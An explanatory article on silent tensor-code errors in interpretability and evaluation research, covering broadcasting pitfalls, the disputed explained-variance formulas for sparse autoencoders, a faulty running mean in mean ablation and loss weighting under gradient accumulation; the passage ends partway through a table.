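# Shape-typed and statically checked tensor code in AI safety research

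## Tensors, shapes and errors that raise no alarm

Shape checking is a way to catch mistakes in code that works on tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold nearly all the data in machine learning programs. A tensor can have any number of axes. A list of numbers has one, a table has two, and a color image has three (height, width and color). A tensor's shape lists the sizes of its axes in order, so a table with 4 rows and 3 columns has shape (4, 3). A shape checker compares the shapes the programmer intended with the shapes the program produces. Some checkers do this while the program runs, and others analyze the source code beforehand.

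AI safety research depends on tensor code in two places. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by recording its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), averaging them over many prompts, and switching off parts of the model to see how much the answer changes. People who evaluate models run them on sets of tasks, store the scores in tables by model, task and attempt, and reduce those tables to a percentage or a ranking. In both cases, the main result is often a single number calculated through a series of averages, differences and ratios. If one of these steps combines the wrong numbers, the program usually still produces a result, often a believable one.

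### Axes and reductions in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. Suppose a researcher feeds in a batch of 8 prompts, each 10 tokens long, and records one layer with 12 heads, where each head produces 64 features per token. The recording is a tensor of shape (8, 10, 12, 64), with the axes batch, position, head and feature, and it holds 61,440 numbers. Nothing in the tensor marks which axis is which, so the programmer has to remember that axis 1 (counting from zero) is position.

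The order can vary even within one library. The documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, from the popular interpretability library TransformerLens, gives the order above for the vectors inside attention heads. Attention patterns, which hold how strongly each token attends to each other token, are instead ordered batch, head, query position, key position, which puts the head axis one place earlier. The library's developers warn that keeping track of all this will be "the biggest footgun and source of bugs". In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith give newcomers much the same warning about PyTorch, the tensor library beneath most of this work. Nanda also created TransformerLens, so the two warnings amount to little more than one experienced opinion.

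A reduction removes an axis by summing, averaging or taking a maximum along it. Averaging the example over positions turns (8, 10, 12, 64) into (8, 12, 64). PyTorch's keepdim option leaves the reduced axis in place with size 1, which gives (8, 1, 12, 64). Programmers use it so that they can subtract the average from the original tensor, which relies on broadcasting.

### The broadcasting rule

Adding two tensors entry by entry makes obvious sense only if they have the same shape. Array libraries relax this for convenience. The rule, as NumPy's *Broadcasting* states it for the most common Python array library, goes like this:

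1. Line up the two shapes at their right-hand ends. If one has fewer axes, treat the missing ones, on the left, as axes of size 1.
2. Compare the sizes pair by pair. A pair is compatible if the two sizes are equal or if one of them is 1.
3. If any pair is incompatible, stop with an error. Otherwise stretch each axis of size 1, by repeating its values, to the size of its partner.

Multiplying a color image of shape (256, 256, 3) by a list of 3 brightness factors applies one factor to each color. Adding a list of 4 numbers to a table of shape (4, 3) fails because broadcasting compares the list's length with the table's last axis, which has size 3, and not with its first.

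Now take a model whose three predictions are 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the correct answers, the targets, are also 1, 2 and 3. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences, should be 0. But the predictions sit in a tensor of shape (3,) and the targets in one of shape (3, 1), perhaps because they came from a table with a single column. The rule treats the predictions as a row of shape (1, 3) and stretches both tensors to (3, 3). The subtraction then gives every prediction minus every target:

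| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Target 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The squares add up to 12, and the program reports 12/9, about 1.33, for a perfect model.

This number is the squared error averaged over all pairs of predictions and targets. It equals the variance of the predictions, plus the variance of the targets, plus the squared difference between their means. Here that is 2/3 + 2/3 + 0. It doesn't depend on which prediction belongs to which target, so shuffling the predictions doesn't change it. A model that always predicts 2 scores 2/3, half the error of the perfect model, because its predictions have zero variance. Training on this loss would teach a model to output the average target for every input.

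PyTorch's built-in mean squared error function prints a warning when the shapes of its two inputs differ, but a programmer who writes out the subtraction, square and mean by hand gets no warning. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *User warning incorrect target size. Sizes appear to be correct*, a user who got the warning for shapes (32) and (32, 1) had printed both, believed them equal, and asked whether the warning was a bug. Upgrading PyTorch could also change the result of the same line of code. According to PyTorch's *Broadcasting semantics*, adding tensors of shapes (4, 1) and (4) gave a tensor of shape (4, 1) before the library adopted broadcasting and (4, 4) afterward.

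### Five classes of error

Whether anyone notices a tensor mistake depends mostly on what it does to the shape of the result. Tensor mistakes fall into five classes by this effect.

| Class | Example | What the programmer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible sizes | Adding (4, 3) and (4,) | A crash |
| Unintended broadcasting | Subtracting (3, 1) from (3,) | Too many entries, unless a later step averages them away |
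| Swapped axes of equal size | Reading a layer-by-head table as head-by-layer | The expected shape |
| Reduction over the wrong axis | Averaging over prompts instead of tokens | Sometimes an odd shape, sometimes the expected one |
| Right shape, wrong values | Averaging padding along with text | The expected shape |

Incompatible sizes crash the program before it can produce a wrong result. They still waste time, because *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) points out that the crash may come only after heavy computation. Whether a mistake causes a crash depends largely on luck. Alexander Rush, of Harvard's natural language processing group, describes applying a mask of shape (96, 96) to a batch of images of shape (6, 96, 96, 3). The program stops because 96 does not match the 3 color channels. With 96 channels, the same line would have run and masked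 the wrong axes. Similarly, suppose a researcher tries to subtract each prompt's average from a table of 32 prompts by 64 features. The program crashes because the 32 averages don't match the 64 features. With 64 prompts, it runs but subtracts the first prompt's average from the first feature of every prompt, the second prompt's average from the second feature, and so on.

Swapped axes are harder to notice. The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) identified the heads that let the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper measured each head's direct effect on the output, which gives a 12 by 12 table, and it labels head 6 in layer 9 as 9.6. If someone accidentally transposes the table, the value for 9.6 appears under 6.9, but the shape is still (12,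 12).

Worse, the wrong labels are plausible. Head 9.6 is a "name mover", which copies the right name to the output, and 6.9 is an induction head, which helps the model detect that a name has already occurred. Both are real parts of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues also give roles to both heads in the pairs 7.9/9.7 and 10.0/0.10. Head 9.9, another name mover, lies on the diagonal, so its label doesn't change. A specialist who expects direct effects on the output to come from late layers might notice a strong effect in layer 0, but few others would. In a model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, the transposed table would have the wrong proportions, and a request for layer 20 would crash. Transposing an attention pattern, however, doesn't change its shape in any model, since the query and key axes normally both have the length of the text.

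A reduction over the wrong axis can be detected by checking the output shape if the axes have different sizes. For a tensor of 8 prompts, 10 tokens and 64 features, averaging over tokens gives shape (8, 64), while averaging over prompts gives (10, 64). Later steps often hide this difference. In an example from Rush, the program averages a batch of images along one axis, keeps that axis with size 1, picks the first entry and adds it to another tensor. The final shape is (96, 96, 3) whether the program averages over the batch, the height or the width, because broadcasting restores any size the reduction removed.

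When a computation ends in a scalar, a single number, the shape of the result doesn't show whether the steps before it were right. Suppose an evaluator gives a model three problems with two attempts each, and the model solves the first problem twice, the second never and the third on the second attempt only. To find the share of problems it solves at least once, the evaluator should take the maximum over attempts and then average over problems, which gives 2/3. Taking the maximum over problems and then averaging over attempts gives 1, a perfect score, because the first and second attempts each solved at least one problem. The two calculations differ in shape only at the intermediate step, where the correct one has shape (3,) and the wrong one (2,), and few programs display intermediate shapes. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features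 from a large dictionary. One score for them, explained variance, is also a single number, and researchers have disputed how to calculate it.

The documentation of TransformerLens contains a mistake of this kind. Its opening example is meant to find which component of a tiny model contributes most to the word "road" after "Why did the chicken cross the". The contributions form a tensor of shape (10, 1, 7), for 10 components, 1 prompt and 7 token positions. The code calls PyTorch without specifying an axis, so it gets the index of the largest of all 70 numbers, and then uses that index to look up a name in the list of 10 components. It prints the name of attention layer 3, which is entry 5 in that list. But entry 5 of the 70 numbers belongs to component 0, the token embedding, at position 5. The printed answer is wrong but plausible. If the maximum had fallen at entry 10 or later, the lookup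 would have crashed and revealed the mistake.

Such lines can also spread. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company Mixedbread published example code meant to turn each text into one vector by averaging its token vectors. In *mean pooling code in readme*, the user claralp pointed out that the code divided each text's sum by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and Mixedbread agreed. With texts of 3 and 7 tokens, the code divides both sums by 10. The output has the right shape, and it is correct when the batch contains a single text, so a quick trial with one text would not expose the error. In *Embedding from transformers*, another user, tillwenke, found the same line in a second model's description and remarked that it does not affect cosine similarity. That is true, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors. Any method that uses the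 vectors' lengths would give results that depend on which other texts were in the batch.

The remaining mistakes leave every shape correct: averages taken in the wrong order, wrong weights, missing masks and off-by-one indices. Padding is the standard example. The texts in a batch must have equal length, so the program adds padding tokens to the short ones and uses a mask of ones and zeros to mark which tokens are real. Suppose one text has four tokens with activations 4, 4, 2 and 6, and another has two tokens with activations 3 and 5, followed by two padding tokens with activations 1 and 1. Both texts average 4 over their real tokens, but a mean over all four positions gives 4 for the first and 2.5 for the second. A researcher could conclude that this part of the model responds to longer texts. The result has shape (2,) with or without the mask. Software can also introduce this mistake by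 default. A forum post, *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?*, reports, based on the source code of BERT, an older language model, that if the programmer passes no mask, the program creates one of all ones and so treats padding as text.

Two averages can differ in meaning even when neither is a typing mistake. To switch off an attention head, Wang and colleagues replace its output with its average over other prompts. They compute that average separately for each sentence template because the same position may hold a subject in one template and a verb in another. An average across all templates would have the same shape but would blur the grammatical information they wanted to preserve, so choosing between the two takes knowledge of the experiment.

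### Why review lets them through

Reviewers mostly read a paper's text and figures, and few people read the code. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility in machine learning, observes that a mistake in the code may invalidate an experiment without showing in the text or figures. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), most research code is written by scientists who program as a means to an end and rarely have access to expert review. The same paper cites a 2015 estimate that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis is practically certain to contain at least one error that alters its output.

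Some evidence suggests that reading the code helps reviewers check a paper's claims. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI agents reviewing statistical analyses found code that ran without error but computed the wrong quantity, a problem the human reviewers had not raised. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) counts 28 cases in which an AI reviewer used the source code behind a paper in a Nature-family journal to test the paper's claims. Neither study covers safety research or shows how many errors the AI reviewers missed.

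Publishing code and data does not prevent silent errors either. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public rankings of AI agents, both with published records, and found four errors that produced plausible numbers and no error message. On a customer-service test, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points because the grading code never ran on about half of its episodes, and the leaderboard recorded those as failures. Once Liu graded them, the gap closed. A cost column counted some model calls twice, so a run that cost $74.99 was listed at $149.98, which is also a plausible price. Liu thinks a review of any single component would probably have missed the errors, because each component was sensible by itself and the errors arose from how two of them interacted. Nobody has tested this, but the maintainers of one leaderboard reproduced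 the three errors that affected it. None of the four was a shape error, so a shape checker would not have caught them, which limits what such tools can do for evaluations.

### Checks during the run and before it

A runtime check compares shapes while the program runs, using the actual sizes, but it covers only the lines that a given run reaches, with the sizes of that run. jaxtyping's *Array annotations* describes a notation for such checks, where the programmer writes the expected shape next to each input and output of a function.

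A static check examines source code without running the program on real data, so it can cover branches that no test has reached. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) argues for static checks using a bug in PyTorch itself, where two layers of the library made different assumptions about how many axes a tensor should have. A static analysis can compare the two assumptions directly, whereas a test exposes the bug only if it builds the right combination of tensors, sends them down the right path and then fails visibly.

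Source code seldom fixes the size of a batch or the length of a text, so static checkers use symbolic dimensions, which are names that stand for sizes. Suppose a program stacks matrices B, C and B vertically and multiplies a matrix A by the result. If B has p rows and C has q, then A must have 2p + q columns. Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes*, the documentation of a static checker for Python, shows this kind of arithmetic in shape annotations. Symbols also help with the 12 by 12 table. If a function is declared to return a table of shape (L, H) but returns one of shape (H, L), a checker that reasons with the symbols can reject it, even though L and H are both 12 in GPT-2 small. A runtime check that compares only sizes would accept it. Libraries with named axes address the same problem by letting code refer to axes by name, such as "layer" and "head", instead of by position.

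Very few research programs have shape annotations throughout. Gradual typing is a type system that allows parts of a program to remain unannotated, and the checker either skips those parts or leaves them to run-time checks. When a gradual checker reports no errors, it may therefore have verified the code or may have had nothing to verify.

A checker can miss an error, or it can raise a false alarm by warning about correct code. Reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other. A checker that forbids all broadcasting would stop the calculation that gave 12/9, but it would also reject a small GPT model that adds position vectors of shape (T, N) to token vectors of shape (B, T, N), which Pyrefly displays as ordinary working code. A checker that permits every legal broadcast accepts the GPT model, but it misses the 12/9 error unless an annotation states that the difference should have shape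 (3,). A warning also helps only if the programmer believes it, and the forum user with shapes (32) and (32, 1) was unsure whether to believe theirs. No setting of a shape checker would catch the error in the padded average, because the shapes agree and the error lies in which tokens count as text.

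## The explained-variance metric for sparse autoencoders

Explained variance is a standard score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but researchers have computed it with at least two formulas. Both run without crashing or producing a wrong shape, yet on the same small data set one can give 98% and the other 49.5%.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, describe the basic version of these networks. An encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative entries to zero, which gives a long list h of feature strengths. A decoder multiplies h by a second matrix and adds another constant vector, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

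‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries and λ sets the penalty on active features. Researchers call the number of nonzero entries in h the SAE's L0. An SAE with a low L0 is sparse, which should make it easier to interpret, but it usually reconstructs less accurately.

Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so most papers that propose a new kind of SAE compare reconstruction accuracy at a given L0. Raw squared error is hard to compare because it grows with the scale of the activations. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, a report on an early set of public SAEs, uses the usual solution and divides the mean squared error by the overall variance of the activations. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the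 average activation. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU.

Explained variance is a limited measure of an SAE's quality. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many features could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 and reveal nothing about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two SAEs, trained on artificial data with known features, that both explain about 90% of the variance. They score 0.64 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 means that the SAE learned every true feature exactly. Still, researchers have reasons to keep using reconstruction error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tracked ten metrics through a training run and found that none separated SAEs as clearly and stably as mean squared error. Some alternatives are very noisy. In some settings, repeated runs of one SAEBench test on the same SAE varied by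 16 to 39% of the average score.

### Two formulas under one name

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out the discrepancy in a forum post. Let μ be the average activation over all samples. The two formulas are

FVU A = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − μ‖²

FVU B = average of (‖x − x̂‖² ÷ ‖x − μ‖²)

Formula A averages the squared errors and the squared distances from the mean separately, then divides the first average by the second. Formula B computes this ratio for each sample and then averages the ratios. According to Heimersheim, the code of SAEBench and of SAELens, a library for training and evaluating SAEs, used formula B.

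Suppose the activations are single numbers, −10, −1, 1 and 10, and the SAE misses each by 1. The mean is 0.

| Activation | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Average | 1 | 50.5 | 0.505 |

Formula A gives 1/50.5, about 0.02, and formula B gives 0.505. The same SAE therefore explains 98% or 49.5% of the variance.

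Both formulas average the four ratios in the last column, but with different weights. B weights every sample equally, while A weights each one by its squared distance from the mean, so the two outer points get 99% of the weight. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the inner half of the data badly and still score almost as well under A. This is a reason to prefer B if every token matters equally. However, B can become very large when samples are close to the mean, and it divides by zero when a sample is exactly at the mean. If the inner activations were −0.1 and 0.1 and the errors stayed the same, A would still be 0.02, but B would be about 50, for an explained variance of roughly −4,900%.

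Heimersheim also mentions a third version, which computes the FVU for each dimension of the activation vector and averages the results. If the vectors have two dimensions, with variances 100 and 1, and the mean squared error is 1 in each, Formula A gives 2/101, again about 0.02, while the third version gives the average of 0.01 and 1, again 0.505. The third version also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the two dimensions are uncorrelated, and their errors are too, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each dimension a variance of 50.5, and the third version drops to 0.02 for the same reconstruction. Rotation doesn't affect Formula A because it uses only the lengths of vectors.

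### The K-means comparison

Heimersheim came across the problem while testing whether high explained variance is evidence that SAEs have found something real. SAEs compress activations of 512 numbers into about 100 active features with little loss, which he at first considered fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of a few features. But SAEs might just be exploiting clusters in the activations, in which case an ordinary clustering method should do about as well.

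He chose K-means, which places a fixed number of centers among the data and assigns each activation to one of them. That center serves as the reconstruction, so K-means behaves like an SAE with an L0 of 1. He used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and set the number of clusters to 4,096 and 16,384 to match the dictionary sizes of the available SAEs. He computed the K-means scores with his own code and copied the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEBench results.

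In the first version of the post, K-means seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance with one feature per token, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 (more than 100 active features per token on average) matched it. Heimersheim warned that he might be "comparing apples to oranges".

Josh Engels tried to reproduce this. On GPT-2, clustering explained about 87% of the variance, against about 95% for an SAE with 32 active features. On Pythia, clustering explained only 60%. When he scored his own clusters with Heimersheim's FVU code, the figure rose to 72%. He traced the difference to the denominator, where Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean.

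Without that subtraction, the denominator is the average of ‖x‖², which equals the variance plus ‖μ‖². It is too large whenever the mean isn't zero, so the FVU comes out too small. Heimersheim published logs with both calculations, and the K-means runs on a million tokens look like this:

| Layer | Clusters | Explained variance, mean not subtracted | Explained variance, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
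| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The unexplained part in layer 4 went from 19.6% to 28.0% with the smaller number of clusters and from 17.4% to 24.9% with the larger. In both cases the faulty figure is 0.70 times the correct one. In layer 3 the factor is 0.78 both times. That is what the algebra predicts, since the factor depends on the layer's activations and not on the method that reconstructs them. Engels's two scores leave 28% and 40% unexplained, which is again a factor of 0.70. (The forgotten mean doesn't explain why his clusters did worse than Heimersheim's to begin with.)

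The mistake shrinks the unexplained variance by a fixed factor, so it raises the scores of weak methods most. Heimersheim also tried a stronger baseline in layer 4, which combined clustering with 200 directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Its score fell by only 2.6 points after the correction, from 94.0% to 91.4%, while the score for plain K-means with 4,096 clusters fell by 8.5 points.

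Heimersheim nevertheless listed the missing mean as the minor correction. The major one was that his K-means scores used formula A, while the SAE scores from Neuronpedia used formula B. The SAEs scored lower under B than they would have under A, so the comparison was unfair to them even after he fixed his own code. In the corrected post, which uses A throughout, K-means explains 72 to 87% of the variance. This is comparable to basic SAEs, but better SAEs often exceed 90%.

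He concluded that the corrected result is evidence neither for nor against SAEs. He described the work as a weekend experiment and suspected that its SAEs were weak. In a tentative run on random data, K-means scored 70 to 85%, but he had not checked the code and told readers not to trust it. If the result is correct, we could learn very little about a language model from a score in that range.

### A bug or another definition

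Readers of the SAELens code disagreed about which formula it contained. One commenter thought that, as in formula A, it summed the numerator and the denominator separately. Heimersheim replied that this sum runs over the entries of each vector, not over the samples. The code averages over samples after the division, in a line that joins the values from all batches and takes their mean. Another commenter read the same code and asked twice where formula B came from.

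That later line handles every metric by name. It is correct for squared error, because the mean squared error is the average of the per-sample squared errors, but for a ratio it produces B. Each piece of code is reasonable alone, and combining them causes the problem, as with the leaderboard errors that Liu found.

One commenter thought B was almost certainly a bug, since it is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can easily be close to zero. Heimersheim had the impression that people saw A and B as alternative definitions to choose between. He preferred A. He and another researcher, Lucius Bushnaq, could not think of a natural quantity that B corresponds to. Heimersheim described B as something like an average of relative improvements.

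Calling B a bug seems more accurate, if only because of the name. Readers will assume that "explained variance" is a share of the variance, and B isn't one. A program could still sensibly report the average relative error per sample, with some protection against tiny denominators.

How much damage the formula does depends on the comparison. Heimersheim plotted A against B for a range of SAEs and found them roughly proportional within a layer, with a different ratio in layer 3 than in layer 4. This is what one would expect if an SAE's squared errors are unrelated to how far the activations lie from the mean. Write d for the squared distance of a sample from the mean. Then

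FVU B ÷ FVU A = (average of d) × (average of 1/d)

In the example with four numbers, this is 50.5 × 0.505, or about 25.5. The right-hand side does not depend on the SAE, so every SAE on the same layer gets the same factor, and ranking them by A or by B gives the same order. The factor is also never below 1, which fits with the SAEs having looked worse under B.

The order can change if an SAE does relatively better near the mean. Suppose a second SAE has squared errors of 9 on the outer points and 0.25 on the inner ones. It explains less of the variance than the first SAE under A (91% versus 98%) but more under B (83% versus 49.5%). Heimersheim's plot suggests that such reversals are uncommon among the SAEs he looked at, but those came from two layers of one small model. He concluded that the choice makes little difference for comparing SAEs as long as everyone is consistent, though his K-means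 comparison had not been.

After the discussion he contacted the developers of SAEBench about replacing the formula or offering both, and expected to do the same for SAELens. Changing the code does not change numbers people have already copied from it, so anyone who compares an old SAEBench score with a new calculation still has to find out which formula produced the old one.

### Shapes at each step

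Let N be the number of samples and D the number of dimensions in each activation. The three versions go through these shapes:

| Step | Formula A | Formula B | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations x | (N, D) | (N, D) | (N, D) |
| Reconstructions x̂ | (N, D) | (N, D) | (N, D) |
| Mean activation μ | (D,) | (D,) | (D,) |
| x − x̂ | (N, D) | (N, D) | (N, D) |
| x − μ | (N, D) | (N, D) | (N, D) |
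| Square both, then reduce one axis | (N,) and (N,) | (N,) and (N,) | (D,) and (D,) |
| Next operation | Average each: two scalars | Divide: (N,) | Divide: (D,) |
| Last operation | Divide: scalar | Average: scalar | Average: scalar |

Every operation is legal, and the only broadcast, the subtraction of μ from x, is intended. All three calculations have consistent shapes and end in a scalar, so a shape checker finds no error whether it treats N and D as symbols or compares actual sizes. This is a wrong value with the right shape, one of the five classes described earlier.

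An annotation requiring the division to produce a scalar could rule out B, but a programmer would write it only after deciding on A. Someone who had B in mind, or who was writing a function to feed the general averaging line in SAELens, would declare the ratio to have shape (N,), and the check would pass.

Shape checking also fails to catch a missing mean subtraction, since x and x − μ both have shape (N, D). Declaring that μ has shape (D,) would catch two related mistakes, provided that a tool enforces the declaration. If the programmer forgets to specify an axis when computing μ, the result is a single number, which broadcasting subtracts from every entry without raising an error. If the programmer averages over dimensions instead of samples and keeps the reduced axis, the result has shape (N, 1), which also broadcasts.

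### Telling the formulas apart

A written definition settles which number the code should produce. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with artificial data, defines explained variance as 1 minus the ratio of the average ‖x − x̂‖² to the total variance. It defines the total variance as the average ‖x‖² minus ‖μ‖². This is formula A, with the subtraction of the mean term written out explicitly.

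A definition in words makes it less clear which formula was used. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes SAEBench's explained variance, which it uses, as the fraction of variance that the reconstruction preserves. Most readers would take that to mean A, but the SAEBench code that Heimersheim examined computed B. The SAEBench paper doesn't mention explained variance in its description of the benchmark's core metrics. It does give a formula for another reconstruction score, loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

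The definition should also state which tokens it includes. Karvonen and colleagues leave out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some SAEs were never trained on them. Including them would change N and possibly the score, but no shape checker would report a different number of samples as an error.

Once the metric is defined, a programmer can test the code on data with a known answer, but the most obvious tests don't detect the use of formula B. A perfect reconstruction gives an FVU of 0 under both A and B, and an SAE that always outputs the mean gives 1 under both, because every individual ratio is 1. The second test would still have caught the missing mean. With the faulty denominator, that SAE would have appeared to explain about 30% of the variance in layer 4 of Pythia-70M, even though it ignores its input.

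The example with −10, −1, 1 and 10 has the opposite weakness. It separates A from B, but because its mean is 0, forgetting to subtract the mean changes nothing. Adding 10 to every number fixes this. The activations are then 0, 9, 11 and 20, and the SAE again misses each by 1:

| Calculation | FVU | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 0.020 | 98.0% |
| Formula B | 0.505 | 49.5% |
| Formula A without subtracting the mean | 0.007 | 99.3% |

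A test that checks for 0.020 would catch both mistakes but not the per-dimension version, which is identical to A in one dimension. The test data therefore need a second dimension with a different variance.

The other safeguard is a reference implementation, one piece of code that everyone uses to compute the score. During the forum discussion, Engels and Adam Karvonen suggested that Heimersheim load his clusters into SAEBench as if they were an SAE and score them with its code. The K-means and SAE scores would then have been comparable, whichever formula the code used. But this would not have revealed that the formula was B, and everyone who relied on the code would have kept reporting B as explained variance.

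## Averages that weight samples wrongly

The two explained-variance formulas weight samples differently, and a programmer could have picked either one on purpose. In two other documented cases, a wrong divisor produced unintended weights. One is a running average in interpretability code. The other is the training loss in widely used language-model libraries, where the error lasted about three years after someone first noticed it.

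### Mean ablation

The simplest way to ablate, or switch off, a feature inside a model is to set its value to zero. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used on attention heads, instead replaces the value with its average over a set of prompts.

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits, small sets of features that are enough for a model to do a task. They used mean ablation because setting features to zero would force the circuit to include features that are active in every prompt. If every prompt in a task contains Python code, for example, setting a Python-detecting feature to zero would hurt the model, so the circuit would have to include it. Setting that feature to its mean changes almost nothing, so the circuit needs only features that vary between prompts.

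The replacement value used in an ablation can change the conclusion. In the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, zero-ablating an attention head in a smaller Gemma model cut one SAE feature by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. This is one head in one model, but it shows why the means need to be computed correctly.

Caples and colleagues placed four SAEs in Gemma 9B, roughly ten layers apart, and trained a mask that keeps some features and replaces the others with their means. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct next token minus its score for an incorrect one. A circuit's faithfulness is its performance divided by the full model's. One circuit with fewer than 20 features reached 95% faithfulness. In the reverse test, called completeness, they replaced the circuit's features with their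 means in the full model and checked that performance fell toward zero, so both scores depend on the means.

### A divisor that counts batches

A program can average many samples without storing them all. It keeps a running mean m and updates it with each new sample x:

m ← m + (x − m) ÷ n

Here n is the number of samples so far, including the new one. With samples 4, 8 and 3, the running mean is correctly 4, then 6, then 5.

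A reader reusing the code from the Gemma post commented that n was the number of the current batch, not the number of samples. The quoted code processes 40 batches of 16 prompts. In the first batch n is always 1, so each prompt overwrites the previous one and only the sixteenth remains. In the second n is always 2, so each prompt gets half of the total weight when it arrives, and so on up to batch 40.

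Each update in batch k multiplies the weight of everything before it by (k − 1)/k, and each batch has 16 updates. The product of these factors over batches k + 1 to 40 telescopes, so the first k batches together have a share of (k/40)^16 in the final average.

| Batches | Prompts | Correct share of the weight | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 320 | 50% | 0.0015% |
| 21–30 | 160 | 25% | 1.0% |
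| 31–35 | 80 | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| 36–39 | 64 | 10% | 54.9% |
| 40 | 16 | 2.5% | 33.3% |

The last row is 1 − (39/40)^16. The code runs the model on all 640 prompts and then practically ignores the first half.

The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this loss. It is about 77 for these weights, compared with 640 for 640 equal weights. The faulty mean is therefore as noisy as an ordinary average of about 77 prompts, and its standard error is about 2.9 times as large as it should be.

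The reader ran a simulation with 104 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, in 13 batches of 8, and repeated it a thousand times. The faulty mean was right on average, but its spread was clearly more than the roughly 0.1 expected of an ordinary mean. This is consistent with the algebra, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.20, twice the correct figure.

The simulation drew its numbers independently, so their order didn't matter, but in a real data set it might. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on half of the 640 prompts and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 5. If the prompts are in random order, an ordinary average of 640 prompts typically differs from the long-run mean by 0.2, and the faulty average by 0.6. If all the prompts with the value 10 come first, the faulty average is nearly 0, and mean ablation unintentionally becomes zero ablation.

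A feature with the same value on every prompt still gets the right mean, because the weights add up to 1. Features that vary between prompts get the wrong means, and those are the ones that Caples and colleagues wanted in their circuits. Nobody has published how much this changed the faithfulness or completeness scores. The reader was also unsure, and Caples and colleagues replied to other comments in the thread but not to this one. With shuffled prompts, an error of 0.6 on a mean of 5 seems unlikely to overturn the 95% faithfulness result, but confirming this would require a rerun with the right divisor. The correction is to replace the batch number with the number of completed batches times 16, plus the position within the current batch.

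### A shape error in the same function

A shape checker would probably have flagged this code for a different reason. The program creates the running mean with shape (d_sae,), which is one entry per SAE feature. The reader quoted that line but not the one that records the features, so their shape has to be inferred. The code uses TransformerLens, whose *transformer_lens.components.embed* gives activations the axes batch, position and model dimension. For a single prompt of T tokens, the recorded features would then most likely have shape (1, T, d_sae). On the first update, broadcasting would expand the running mean across all positions, and it would keep the larger shape from then on.

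An annotation that requires the old mean and the new value to have the same shape would stop the program at that update. But the broadcast there is harmless, because Caples and colleagues wanted a separate mean for each token position, and the larger shape stores those means. Their prompts follow templates in which each position has its own role. To fix the error, the programmer would start with a tensor of the right shape. The check would then pass, but the weights would still be wrong unless the error had led someone to reread the whole function. The divisor is a whole number with no axes, so a shape checker can't detect a mistake in its value.

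### A mean of means

The training error also comes from a divisor, but it affects how much each token counts. A training program computes a loss (a number for how badly the model predicts the next tokens) over a batch of texts, then uses the gradient of the loss to change the model's weights in the direction that lowers it. A large batch may not fit in memory, so gradient accumulation splits it into mini-batches, adds up their gradients and changes the weights once at the end. This should have the same effect as processing the whole batch together.

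The standard loop, shown in Hugging Face's guide to its training library Accelerate, divides the loss of each mini-batch by the number of mini-batches. For language models, that loss is usually already a mean over tokens, so the total is a mean of means. This equals the mean over all tokens if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, but generally not otherwise.

A user called Atry gave an example in *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, a report to the developers of Hugging Face's Transformers library. One text has 11 tokens and another has 101. The first token of a text has nothing before it to predict it from, which leaves 10 and 100 predictions. Suppose the average loss is 3 on the short text and 2 on the long one:

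| | Short text | Long text | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 10 | 100 | |
| Sum of losses | 30 | 200 | |
| Weight per prediction, overall mean | 1/110 | 1/110 | 230/110 = 2.09 |
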